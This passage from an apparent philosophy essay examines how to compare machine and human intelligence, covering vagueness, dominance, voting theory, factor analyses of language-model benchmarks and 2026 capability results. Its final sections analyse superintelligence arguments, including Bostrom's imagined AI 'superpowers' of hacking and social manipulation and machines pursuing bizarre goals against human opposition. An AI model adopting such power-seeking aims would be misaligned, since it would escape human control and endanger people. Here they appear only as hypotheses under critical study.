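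- F is the adjective, such as "tall" or "intelligent", and x ≥ y means that x is at least as F as y.
- P is the set of acceptable ways of making the adjective precise.
- F(x, p) means that x counts as F when we make the adjective precise in way p.

Suppose Sean is 5 foot 8 and Jude is 5 foot 7, and the cutoff for being tall could reasonably be anywhere between 5 foot 6 and 6 foot. If Jude is tall under a given cutoff, so is Sean, and with a cutoff of 5 foot 8, only Sean is tall. So Sean is taller, although nobody has decided on the cutoff.

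By the same reasoning, people who rely on the ordinary concept of intelligence can compare two minds without first choosing a definition, as long as every acceptable definition would give the same answer. The comparison between Sue and Dick fails this test, because we could make "clever" precise by counting only skill with numbers or only skill with people, and the answers would differ.

Kamp's rule wrongly makes an ordinary adult and a far more capable machine equally intelligent, because every acceptable way of making "intelligent" precise would count both as intelligent. Klein illustrates the flaw with the word "an", which is longer than "a" even though no reasonable way of making "long word" precise would count "an" as long.

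Klein's solution is to look at a smaller group. Among words of one or two letters, "an" is long and "a" is not. Likewise, if we look only at the adult and the machine, we can call the machine the intelligent one. For Klein, x is more F than y if x counts as F and y does not in some group that contains them both. He also requires that there be no group containing both in which y counts as F and x does not.

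*The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* describes a similar account by Lewis and McConnell-Ginet, on which x is taller than y if we could draw a line that makes x tall and y not tall. This works for "tall" because no other line would reverse the order. But one line for "clever" could favour Sue and another Dick, which would make each cleverer than the other. Klein therefore treats "Sue is cleverer than Dick" as true if it comes out true however we settle the criteria, false if it comes out false however we settle them, and otherwise as having no truth value.

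### Two machines and a human

The simplest way to get such agreement is for one mind to dominate another, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect considered and better in at least one. The scores below are invented, and a point is assumed to mean as much in one ability as in another.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Average | Weakest score | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
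| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 76.7 | 60 | 80 |
| Machine B | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 30 | 90 |

Machine A dominates the human, with leads of 40, 30 and 10 points. If the three abilities have weights m, w and p, A's overall lead is:

40m + 30w + 10p

A weight can't be negative, because then a better score would count against whoever earned it, and the weights can't all be zero. So the total is positive whichever weights we choose.

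We can check rules that don't use averages by raising the human's scores to A's one at a time, from (50, 50, 50) to (90, 50, 50), then to (90, 80, 50) and finally to (90, 80, 60). If a rule rewards higher scores, no step can lower the overall rating. Even if only the weakest ability counts, the rating stays at 50 for two steps and then rises to 60. (A machine that stopped at (90, 80, 50) would only tie with the human under that rule, so it is safer to be ahead in everything than to be ahead in some things and level in the rest.)

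Machine B leads the human by 45 points in mathematics and 40 in writing but trails by 20 in planning. If mathematics and writing have equal weights and planning has a share p of the total weight, B's average is 92.5 − 62.5p. This is above the human's average of 50 as long as planning carries less than 68 percent of the weight.

Few people would weight planning so heavily, but B also loses if we judge each by its weakest ability, which can be a sensible rule. Someone who writes brilliantly but can't plan would be a poor choice to lead an expedition. The planning weight above which B falls behind also depends on how we combine the scores. It is about 55 percent if we multiply them, using the weights as exponents.

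We also can't rank the two machines without choosing a weighting. B's average is higher than A's if planning counts for less than 20 percent of the weight and lower if it counts for more. Rival scoring systems like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y could rank the machines' intelligence in different orders and still both rank A above the human.

Not every rule linguists have proposed rewards higher scores. Galit Sassoon suggested that we call people intelligent if they reach a standard in enough respects, and compare them by counting the respects in which they reach it. If the standard is 40, the human and machine A both reach it in three respects, so they come out equally intelligent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject this method because someone could be ahead in every respect and still count as only equally intelligent.

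People can also have too much of some qualities. Noticing patterns is a sign of intelligence, but someone who sees patterns in random noise isn't more intelligent for it. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) would deal with such cases by measuring how close someone comes to the ideal amount. A higher score is then always better, so we can use dominance again.

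### Abilities as voters

Cases like machine B raise the question of whether there is a good general method for combining abilities. D'Ambrosio and Hedden address it with voting theory. They treat the people or machines we want to compare as candidates, and each ability as a voter who ranks them.

Majority rule is the obvious method to try first. Suppose a company releases three models in turn, with these scores for mathematics, writing and planning:

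- First model: 10, 20, 30
- Second model: 20, 30, 10
- Third model: 30, 10, 20

The second model beats the first at mathematics and writing, and the third beats the second at mathematics and planning. By majority rule, each model is more intelligent than the one before. But the first model beats the third at writing and planning, so the same rule makes the first more intelligent than the third, and the ranking is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in elections in the eighteenth century.

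If each model dominates the one before it, the last dominates the first. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs a sense of "better" with this property, because otherwise a long series of improvements might end with a machine no better than the first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods have problems too. His conditions for a good method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains for elections, become the following when D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply them to adjectives such as "intelligent":

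- The method uses only the order of the minds in each ability, not the size of the gaps between them.
- It ranks all the minds, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one mind is ahead of another in every ability, it is ahead overall.
- The ranking of any two minds depends only on how those two perform.
- There is no single ability in which a lead always guarantees a lead overall.

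Arrow's theorem is that no method can meet all these conditions when there are at least three minds to rank. (With several abilities but only two minds, majority rule meets them all.) If all six conditions applied to "intelligent", we could call one mind more intelligent than another in some respect, but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible, since people seem to use such words successfully. They conclude that at least one condition must be dropped, but they would keep the one about being ahead in every ability, which they call "almost incontestable". So Arrow's theorem gives us no reason to doubt that machine A is more intelligent than the human.

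### Ways round the theorem

We could stop requiring a complete ranking and call one mind more intelligent than another only if it dominates, meaning that it is at least as good at everything and better at something. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this would leave far too many pairs unranked. A machine with scores of 95, 90 and 49 would not be more intelligent than our human, because the human scores one point higher in planning. People would not be more intelligent than chimpanzees either if, as Alexander accepts, chimpanzees are better at some things.

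Kamp's test is less strict, because it requires only that the acceptable ways of making a word precise agree. The machine with 49 for planning has a higher average than the human unless planning carries about 98 percent of the weight. Anyone who finds such a weighting absurd and rejects judging intelligence by the weakest ability alone can call this machine more intelligent without choosing exact weights.

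Another way to avoid the problem is to require a method to work only for realistic combinations of abilities. D'Ambrosio and Hedden use "intelligent" as their example. A person is unlikely to have extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so we might not mind if our method gave no answer for such a person. But machines may well have combinations of abilities that we never see in people. Even for people, this restriction may not be enough, because similar theorems hold when the method has to handle only some of the possible combinations.

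We could also let the ranking of two minds depend on others. In Borda counting, a candidate gets one point for each last place, two for the place above, and so on. Suppose a woman beats a machine at writing and planning but loses to it at mathematics. She scores 5 and the machine scores 4. If we add two more machines that are worse than both of them at writing and planning but fall between them at mathematics, the woman scores 9 and the first machine scores 10, although neither of them has changed.

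D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to use more information than how the minds rank in each ability. If we know how large the gaps between minds are, and can compare a gap in writing with a gap in planning, we can use weighted averages, which meet all of Arrow's other conditions. We must be able to compare gaps across abilities, not just measure them within each one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for the parallel case of voters.

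We would need less information than this if we graded each ability from "terrible" to "excellent" and ranked minds by their middle grade. This works only if a grade means the same thing for every ability, so that "good" at writing is as good as "good" at planning. The middle grade also leaves out a great deal. In the table above, machine B has the highest middle score because its poor planning doesn't affect that score.

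### No answer or a vague one

Weighted averages bring back the problem of choosing weights, because infinitely many weightings are possible and nothing in the meaning of "intelligent" seems to pick out one. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that such comparisons are often vague. They use health to illustrate how this differs from Kamp's account.

Bill has excellent muscles and joints and a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse than his. We can imagine a long series of possible Suzys, each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before. At the start of the series, her heart is worse than Bill's, and she is clearly less healthy than he is. At the end, her heart is so much better than his that she seems healthier overall. Somewhere in between she overtakes him, but no single small improvement seems to make the difference, so "healthier than" is vague in the same way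 as "bald".

By Kamp's rule, neither Suzy nor Bill is at least as healthy as the other in the middle of the series, so the comparison has no answer. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that either Suzy or Bill must be at least as healthy as the other, though it is indeterminate which. They admit that philosophers disagree, and they designed their theory to work on either view.

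If we accept both the average and the rule that the weakest ability decides, the dispute affects what we can say about machine B. By Kamp's rule, it is correct to deny that B is at least as intelligent as the human. If the comparison is vague, the denial is no better supported than the claim, and each speaker can choose a weighting that suits their purposes, as long as they state it. On either view, more tests of the same three abilities won't settle the matter.

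The gradual change from Bill being healthier to Suzy being healthier is a good reason to prefer the vague view. But this reason depends on our judgement that a much better heart can make up for slightly worse joints. Someone who thinks no amount of mathematical ability makes up for bad planning won't accept a similar series of cases for intelligence.

### Abilities on different scales

The limit of 68 percent for machine B depends on the scale examiners use to score planning. If they marked it out of 200 instead of 100, the human would score 100 and B would score 60. The limit would fall to about 52 percent, though nobody's planning had changed. Machine A would still dominate the human, scoring 120 on planning to the human's 100.

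Hedden and Nebel discuss a harder problem: the parts of a concept may be measured on different kinds of scale. The number of words someone knows is on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like height. Some test scores may be on an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius, where differences are meaningful but ratios aren't. For poems we may have only an ordinal scale, if judges can say which of two is better but not by how much.

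Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a theorem about such mixtures. Suppose abilities fall into groups measured on different kinds of scale, and we can't compare amounts in one group with amounts in another. Suppose also that tiny changes in ability never cause sudden jumps in the overall ranking. Given some further conditions similar to Arrow's, any method that ranks all the minds must use one group and ignore the rest. If that group were vocabulary, two people who knew the same number of words would be equally intelligent even if one wrote far better poems. Hedden and Nebel find this incredible, because it is hard to see how poetry could be part of intelligence if it never made a difference.

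Hedden and Nebel think the mistake is in one of the theorem's conditions. If all the measurements of a box double, the box may really be twice as long, wide and high, or someone may have switched from inches to half-inches. A change of units should not affect how we rank things, but a real change might. Khmelnitskaya's framework records only the numbers, which are the same in both cases. Hedden and Nebel propose recording quantities, such as 5 kilograms instead of just 5. If we do that, we have little reason to accept the condition in general, and without it many ways of combining abilities are possible.

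Hedden and Nebel show that different scales need not make an overall ranking of minds impossible, but they don't recommend a particular method. Someone who wants such a ranking still has to choose a method and defend it. Dominance avoids this difficulty because we compare vocabulary with vocabulary and poems with poems, and never have to decide how much larger a vocabulary must be to make up for worse poems.

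### What dominance leaves open

Even when one mind clearly dominates another, several questions remain:

- We don't know how much more intelligent it is. If a scale gives only an order, we could replace A's 90 for mathematics with 51 and keep the same ranking. Dominance therefore can't support "a hundred times as intelligent", or show that a machine "greatly exceeds" people, as Bostrom's definition requires.
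- We don't know whether it has reached a threshold. One worm may dominate another without being intelligent by any ordinary standard.
- We get no verdict when each mind is ahead at something, as with machine B and the human.
- We learn nothing about abilities that are not on the list. If we added repairing furniture, and the human scored 50 and machine A scored 10, A would no longer dominate.

### Choosing the list

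Calling machine A more intelligent than the human requires choosing which abilities to compare, and this looks like defining intelligence. The choice can also decide the result. If we leave planning off the list, machine B dominates the human, just as if we had given planning no weight. Klein adds that the criteria for words like "clever" are open-ended, so nobody can expect to write a complete list.

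Defenders of the ordinary concept can reply that in a clear case all reasonable lists give the same answer, so we don't have to choose between them. People have never agreed on a list for strength, but Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother on every list that anyone would seriously propose. We can also guard against a biased choice by making the list longer. Adding abilities can end a machine's dominance, but it can't give dominance to a machine that is already behind at something on the list.

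This reply is right about clear cases, but it depends on which lists of abilities and which weightings count as reasonable. On a long enough list, almost anyone is ahead at something. A toddler who moves abroad, for example, may end up with a better accent than Einstein had in English. To keep Einstein ahead, we must either leave accents off the list or give them very little weight, and both are judgements about what intelligence is. These judgements are easy to make without a precise definition. But the claim is then that Einstein is ahead on every reasonable list and weighting, which is weaker than dominance on every possible list.

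People may disagree about which tasks to include when comparing machines with humans. One person may include folding laundry because it takes sight, touch and planning, while another may leave it out as a merely physical skill. If a machine outperforms humans at everything except folding laundry, the two may disagree about whether it has surpassed us. They can still agree on the facts if each says which tasks they are counting, and neither needs a definition of intelligence that settles every other case.

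Hedden and Nebel suggest how people might improve a list as they use it. If an overall comparison seems to depend on something besides the listed respects, they take this as a sign that the list is incomplete. Suppose a machine is ahead of a person in knowledge, reasoning and speed, but we hesitate to call it more intelligent because it can't learn anything new. We have discovered that learning matters to us, so we can add it to the list, which then serves as a working definition.

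A critic could abuse this method by adding a new ability every time a machine masters the old ones. To guard against that, we can ask whether the critic would also use the new ability to compare two people. Learning passes this test, since we often call people intelligent because they learn quickly. But the test could easily exclude abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a chair from behind or understanding that a cup will fall if we let go of it, because we don't praise adults' intelligence for them. A machine might lack these abilities, and anyone who claims that it has surpassed us should either include them in the comparison or explain why they don't count.

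## Whether the abilities of machines rise together

Adults who can do algebra can nearly always recognise a chair from behind, so we rarely need to ask whether they can. Alexander's case for calling machines "intelligent" depends on their abilities going together in a similar way. Researchers have now compared the scores of thousands of language models, which gives us evidence about whether this is true.

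### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on different kinds of mental test are positively correlated, meaning that people who do well on one tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between tests. Krakauer (2026) states in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores between people.

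One way to calculate such a share is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If five tests all correlate with each other at r, the best sum captures this share:

(1 + 4r) / 5

Five unrelated tests therefore give 20 percent, which is no more than a single test would capture. If the five tests correlate with each other at 0.5, the figure is 60 percent, and at 0.9 it is 92 percent.

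Finding that a general factor accounts for a large share of the variation in test scores doesn't show what produces that factor. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, but Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise if each test draws on many separate processes and different tests share some of them. Psychologists agree about the correlations but still dispute whether a single capacity produces them.

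Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. He bases this on a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and one of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. If these measurements follow a bell curve and we pick two students at random, the one who is better at mathematics will also have the higher verbal score about 76 percent of the time. If we compare two people's grips instead, the one with the stronger grip in the right hand will also have the stronger grip in the left about 77 percent of the time. Both concepts therefore help us guess one ability from another, but the guess will be wrong for nearly a quarter of pairs.

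The comparison isn't quite even, though. The 0.72 is more impressive because verbal and mathematical questions are different tasks, while squeezing is the same task with either hand. Most people who take the SAT also hope to go to college, and leaving out part of a population usually lowers a correlation. But students need to read well to do either part of the test, which may raise the correlation. Alexander thinks such numbers can be interpreted in two ways. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test, which could be called disappointing for the best chess player on Earth, or remarkable for someone selected only for chess.

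### The football quotient

One critic answered Alexander by inventing a "football quotient", the sum of a person's scores at dribbling, shooting and other skills. It would be useful, and might even help to predict who is good at basketball. But it might undervalue goalkeepers, and two players with the same total could have very different skills. The critic thinks IQ is similar, and that it works for people because they all have roughly the same architecture. Most of us can see, remember last week, use language and control our bodies.

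AI systems can lack any of these. Suppose the football test has a written part and a physical part. People's scores on the two would correlate somewhat, since those who play usually learn the rules. The critic guessed that GPT-4 would score in the top 1 percent on the written part, but it couldn't take the physical part at all. A trained monkey might do the reverse. The critic also called it a bad question whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter, because their designs are too different.

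Whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car is a bad question, since neither system can take the other's test. But we can ask whether GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-3, and the critic accepted that the word "intelligence" is useful for such comparisons. A machine that could both write essays and drive would be easier to compare with a person than either GPT-3 or the car.

A commenter gave a different explanation of why people's abilities go together. All parts of a brain use much the same design of neuron, and that design varies from person to person, so someone with better neurons would be better at many things. The commenter thought that computation and training data might play a similar role in AI, which is close to Alexander's own proposal. The commenter agreed that AI systems have no general factor apart from computation, but considered this a huge exception.

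Both explanations can be right, because abilities may be unrelated across very different designs, such as chatbots and cars, but closely related among language models that differ mainly in size.

### Factor analyses of language models

The earliest studies found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used an exploratory analysis, which derives the factors from the data, and found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a confirmatory analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance, and found a dominant general factor. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly seemed to reflect what models had learned. According to *Quantifying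 construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews both studies, the comprehension factor in the three-factor study correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Later studies use newer models and, in some cases, far more of them. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single strong factor, as did Krakauer. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, and Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a strong general factor and some variation it did not explain.

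| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | The HELM collection | Exploratory factor analysis | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the variance they share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor, 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | General component, about 50% |
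| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | General factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | General component, 90% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor plus one for each benchmark |

The percentages measure different things because the studies used different tests and methods. But all the recent studies found that a language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others.

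Hardy and colleagues also give the best evidence on the commenter's idea. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. After allowing for this factor, the researchers found that size still helped with a test of broad knowledge but made almost no difference to two tests of hard reasoning. Some training methods improved one ability at the expense of another. For example, models tuned to follow instructions were better at doing so but tended to be worse at a looser kind of problem that the researchers call "soft reasoning". The sample of 4,000 entries is less varied than it sounds, because many were modified copies of a few original models. All were language models, so the study can't settle the critic's question about the car.

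Epoch AI uses the general factor to rank models on its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Few models have results on every benchmark, so Epoch AI uses models with results on several to estimate how hard each benchmark is compared with the others. A model gets a higher index value for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI also plots an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, showing the expected score at each index value. It finds that these predictions match the real scores well, whereas they would often be badly wrong if abilities varied independently.

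Epoch AI then looked at the differences between models that the general component leaves out. The next component, which was on the borderline of statistical significance, was high for models that are good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 had the lowest.

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why a single component captures so much of the variation in scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who raise it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Scores would rise together in either world. Epoch AI thinks the Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world,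 because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

This distinction affects forecasts. In the deep world, a machine that has become much better at mathematics is probably better at planning too, even if nobody has tested its planning. In the contingent world, we could expect that only if somebody had also worked to improve its planning. We can't tell from the general factor alone which inference is safe.

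### Which models are in the sample

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Most of the correlation disappears in a class of seven-year-olds. Something similar can happen with language models. A 2019 model is worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, so any sample that includes both will make abilities look closely linked.

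In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between the ranks of models on two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that a benchmark in use since GPT-2 will correlate with most others that cover the same years, while one that includes only models since December 2024 may not.

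Krakauer tried to remove this effect by estimating how fast scores on each test rose over time and then looking only at whether a model was better or worse than expected for its release date. The general component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so time explains some of the correlation but far from all of it.

Krakauer also reports that the general component weakened as developers began building models that reason at length before they answer. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among four models released since September 2024. Krakauer admits that four models are too few to confirm the change. Random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a largest component of around 60 percent, so the drop is weak evidence that abilities have become less correlated.

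Krakauer also removed the general component from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but with five tests, removing the component is enough to make the average correlation about −0.25. The tests had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is much like comparing each of a student's marks with the student's own average. A student who is above that average in some subjects must be below it in others. The correlations that stayed positive, between difficult mathematics and difficult science and between simple arithmetic problems and writing code, are more informative.

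The choice of tests matters as well as the choice of models. Nearly all these benchmarks involve work on a computer, and developers know many of them in advance and try to raise their models' scores. A general factor in such tests is not evidence that a model that is better at chemistry questions will also be better at folding laundry.

Even a perfect correlation between machines' abilities would not show whether machines have surpassed people. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 at mathematics, and 10, 20 and 30 at planning, so that the two abilities are perfectly correlated. A person who scores 50 at both is worse than every model at mathematics and better than every model at planning. A general factor helps us rank machines against each other, but to compare them with people we also need to know how well people do at each task.

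### The same test for people and machines

Scores are also hard to compare when people with the same ability can get different scores. If two pupils are equally good at mathematics but one is still learning English, that pupil will probably get a lower mark on a mathematics test given in English. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability can expect the same score in either group. The mathematics test lacks measurement invariance across fluent speakers and learners of English, because it partly tests the learners' English.

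Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave language models tests that psychologists designed for people. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes until they find it. The token then moves to a box that has not held it before, and the search begins again. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain the token. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their difficulty was in remembering those moves.

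The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers described the same boxes in words as well, so it had trouble using what the picture showed. A low score may therefore mean that a person has a poor memory and might forget a shopping list, but that a model has trouble with pictures and might misread a chart.

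The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and eleven people are a small sample. Two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with roughly the same versions of the tests as people. The other eight had a pattern of difficulty that was unrelated to the human one or the reverse of it, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect of a strange intelligence.

A machine that solves more physics problems than a physicist is better at solving those problems, whatever processes it uses. We need measurement invariance to conclude from this that the machine has more of whatever makes someone a good physicist.

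### What the best systems can do in late 2026

The strongest results are on hard problems with checkable answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports that the model had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. The model also scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a study of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A leading expert would need about a day to solve a typical one, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra answered 98 percent correctly, for less than three dollars per problem.

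Machines have also caught up quickly on a test meant to reward learning something new. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model the organisers tried at launch scored below 1 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' own software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower figure as the model's real score. But people also keep their thoughts between moves, so the higher figure is arguably fairer to compare with human scores.

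OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent, and on the 25 public games it needed 64 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), which is mainly about how much early users disliked the model. One of them called it OpenAI's worst release but praised its skill at finding problems that other models had missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the model has very high intelligence and "very low wisdom", because it can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

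Models' research judgement is even more clearly uneven, far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results. On each of eight machine-learning problems, a model chose the experiments and a separate coding agent carried them out. The study measured "taste" by the computing power needed to reach a given score, so a researcher who needs half as much as an expert has twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the level of the best human attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37.

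Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a different part of research judgement, choosing between proposals before anyone has run an experiment. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was a confident favourite. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the favourite 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and other leading models did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with researchers.

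The only answer key for TASTE is the researchers' opinions, and with only 92 pairs, a score could easily be off by 10 points. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the people and Fable 5 might do better with more time. Still, someone who says AI now has better research judgement than people needs to specify which part of research they mean.

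Models also have weaknesses outside research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models that repeatedly played the same complicated board game showed little sign of learning from experience. This resembles the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing memories.

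The best models are better than almost anyone at solving hard mathematics and physics problems across many specialties, and they can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than people typically need. On the available evidence, experienced researchers are still better at choosing between research proposals, and people improve more with practice at a long game. Comparisons of whole occupations remain mixed because most jobs combine things that machines do very well with things they do badly. Since the best models and people are each better at some things, we can't rank them overall without deciding how much each ability counts.

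Most of the clear victories for machines are on tasks with checkable answers. This would make sense in Epoch AI's contingent world, since developers can train a model by trial and error more easily when a computer can mark the results than when success depends on someone's judgement. The board game doesn't fit this explanation so well, because a player can easily see whether they have won. If the explanation is right, machines may keep improving quickly at mathematics without becoming much better at judging proposals. In the deep world, the same progress should eventually improve their judgement too.

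## Whether intelligence keeps one meaning through the argument

People sometimes begin with machines' scores in mathematics and conclude that machines will take control of the world. If "intelligence" is what connects the two, it has to mean the same thing throughout. Philosophers use the term equivocation for an argument that seems to work only because a word changes its meaning partway through. For example:

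- The fittest members of a population have the most offspring.
- Maria runs marathons and is the fittest person in her town.
- So Maria will have more children than anyone else in town.

Both premises may be true, but "fittest" means best at leaving offspring in the first and having the most endurance in the second. This equivocation is harder to notice than one between a river bank and a bank that holds money, because the two meanings of "fittest" are related. Healthy animals often do leave more offspring.

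"Intelligence" also has several related meanings. Critics say many arguments about superintelligence use the word to mean performance on tests in the evidence, ability to reach goals in the definition, and power over the world in the conclusion. For example, someone might say that a model is intelligent because it answers nearly every physics question correctly, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and that a far more intelligent machine could therefore achieve its goals even if everybody opposed it.

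Moving from one of these things to another isn't always a mistake. A doctor reads the height of the liquid in a thermometer, infers the patient's temperature and suspects an infection. These three things differ, but doctors have good evidence that they go together. People who argue about machines may have such evidence too. They equivocate only if they use the same word for different things and so overlook the need for evidence connecting them.

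### Three conceptions in Bostrom's book

Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Bostrom of equivocating. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) identifies three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book:

- Broad competence is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do.
- A single quantity measures how effective a mind is in general, much as IQ is meant to.
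- Planning skill is the ability to predict events and work out how to reach a goal.

According to Fodor, Bostrom needs a different conception of intelligence at each stage of his argument. When Bostrom argues that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing AI, he means broad competence. For his equations, in which intelligence grows faster the more of it there is, he needs intelligence to be a single quantity. Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to make as many paperclips as possible. Fodor finds this plausible for a machine with only planning skill. But broad competence includes pondering moral dilemmas, writing poetry and examining one's own desires, and he thinks a machine that did all this well would be extraordinarily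 unlikely to go on caring only about paperclips.

Fodor rates how likely four outcomes would be under each conception. The "superpowers" are abilities that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop, such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation.

| Outcome | Broad competence | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth | Very unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Every one of the superpowers | Very likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
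| Bizarre goals, such as making paperclips | Very unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

If the ratings are right, no single conception of intelligence makes all four outcomes likely. Fodor admits that the ratings are vague and subjective, and several people who replied to him disputed them.

One commenter pointed out that growth doesn't require a single quantity, because separate abilities can reinforce each other. Suppose a machine scores 100 at programming and 50 at designing chips, and each ability grows every year by a tenth of the other's level. The scores rise to 105 and 60 after one year and to 111 and 70.5 after two. Eventually both grow by about 10 percent a year. Fodor accepted that this could happen, but said Bostrom had not argued for it and that abilities could just as well hold each other back. Without evidence, nobody can tell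 whether dozens of abilities would mainly reinforce each other or hold each other back.

Bostrom had also said in the book that he didn't need a single quantity. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes Bostrom as saying that his equations are "intended for illustration only" and suggesting that a mind's abilities could be represented in many dimensions instead. Bostrom also said that if somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, since it might be superb at test questions and little else. So he did not assume that high test scores bring power, though other people may.

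### Whether a superintelligence would keep its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a similar charge against the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. They state the argument as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

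Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. In the premise about losing control, "superintelligent" means having more of the general intelligence that people have. In the premise about goals, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal.

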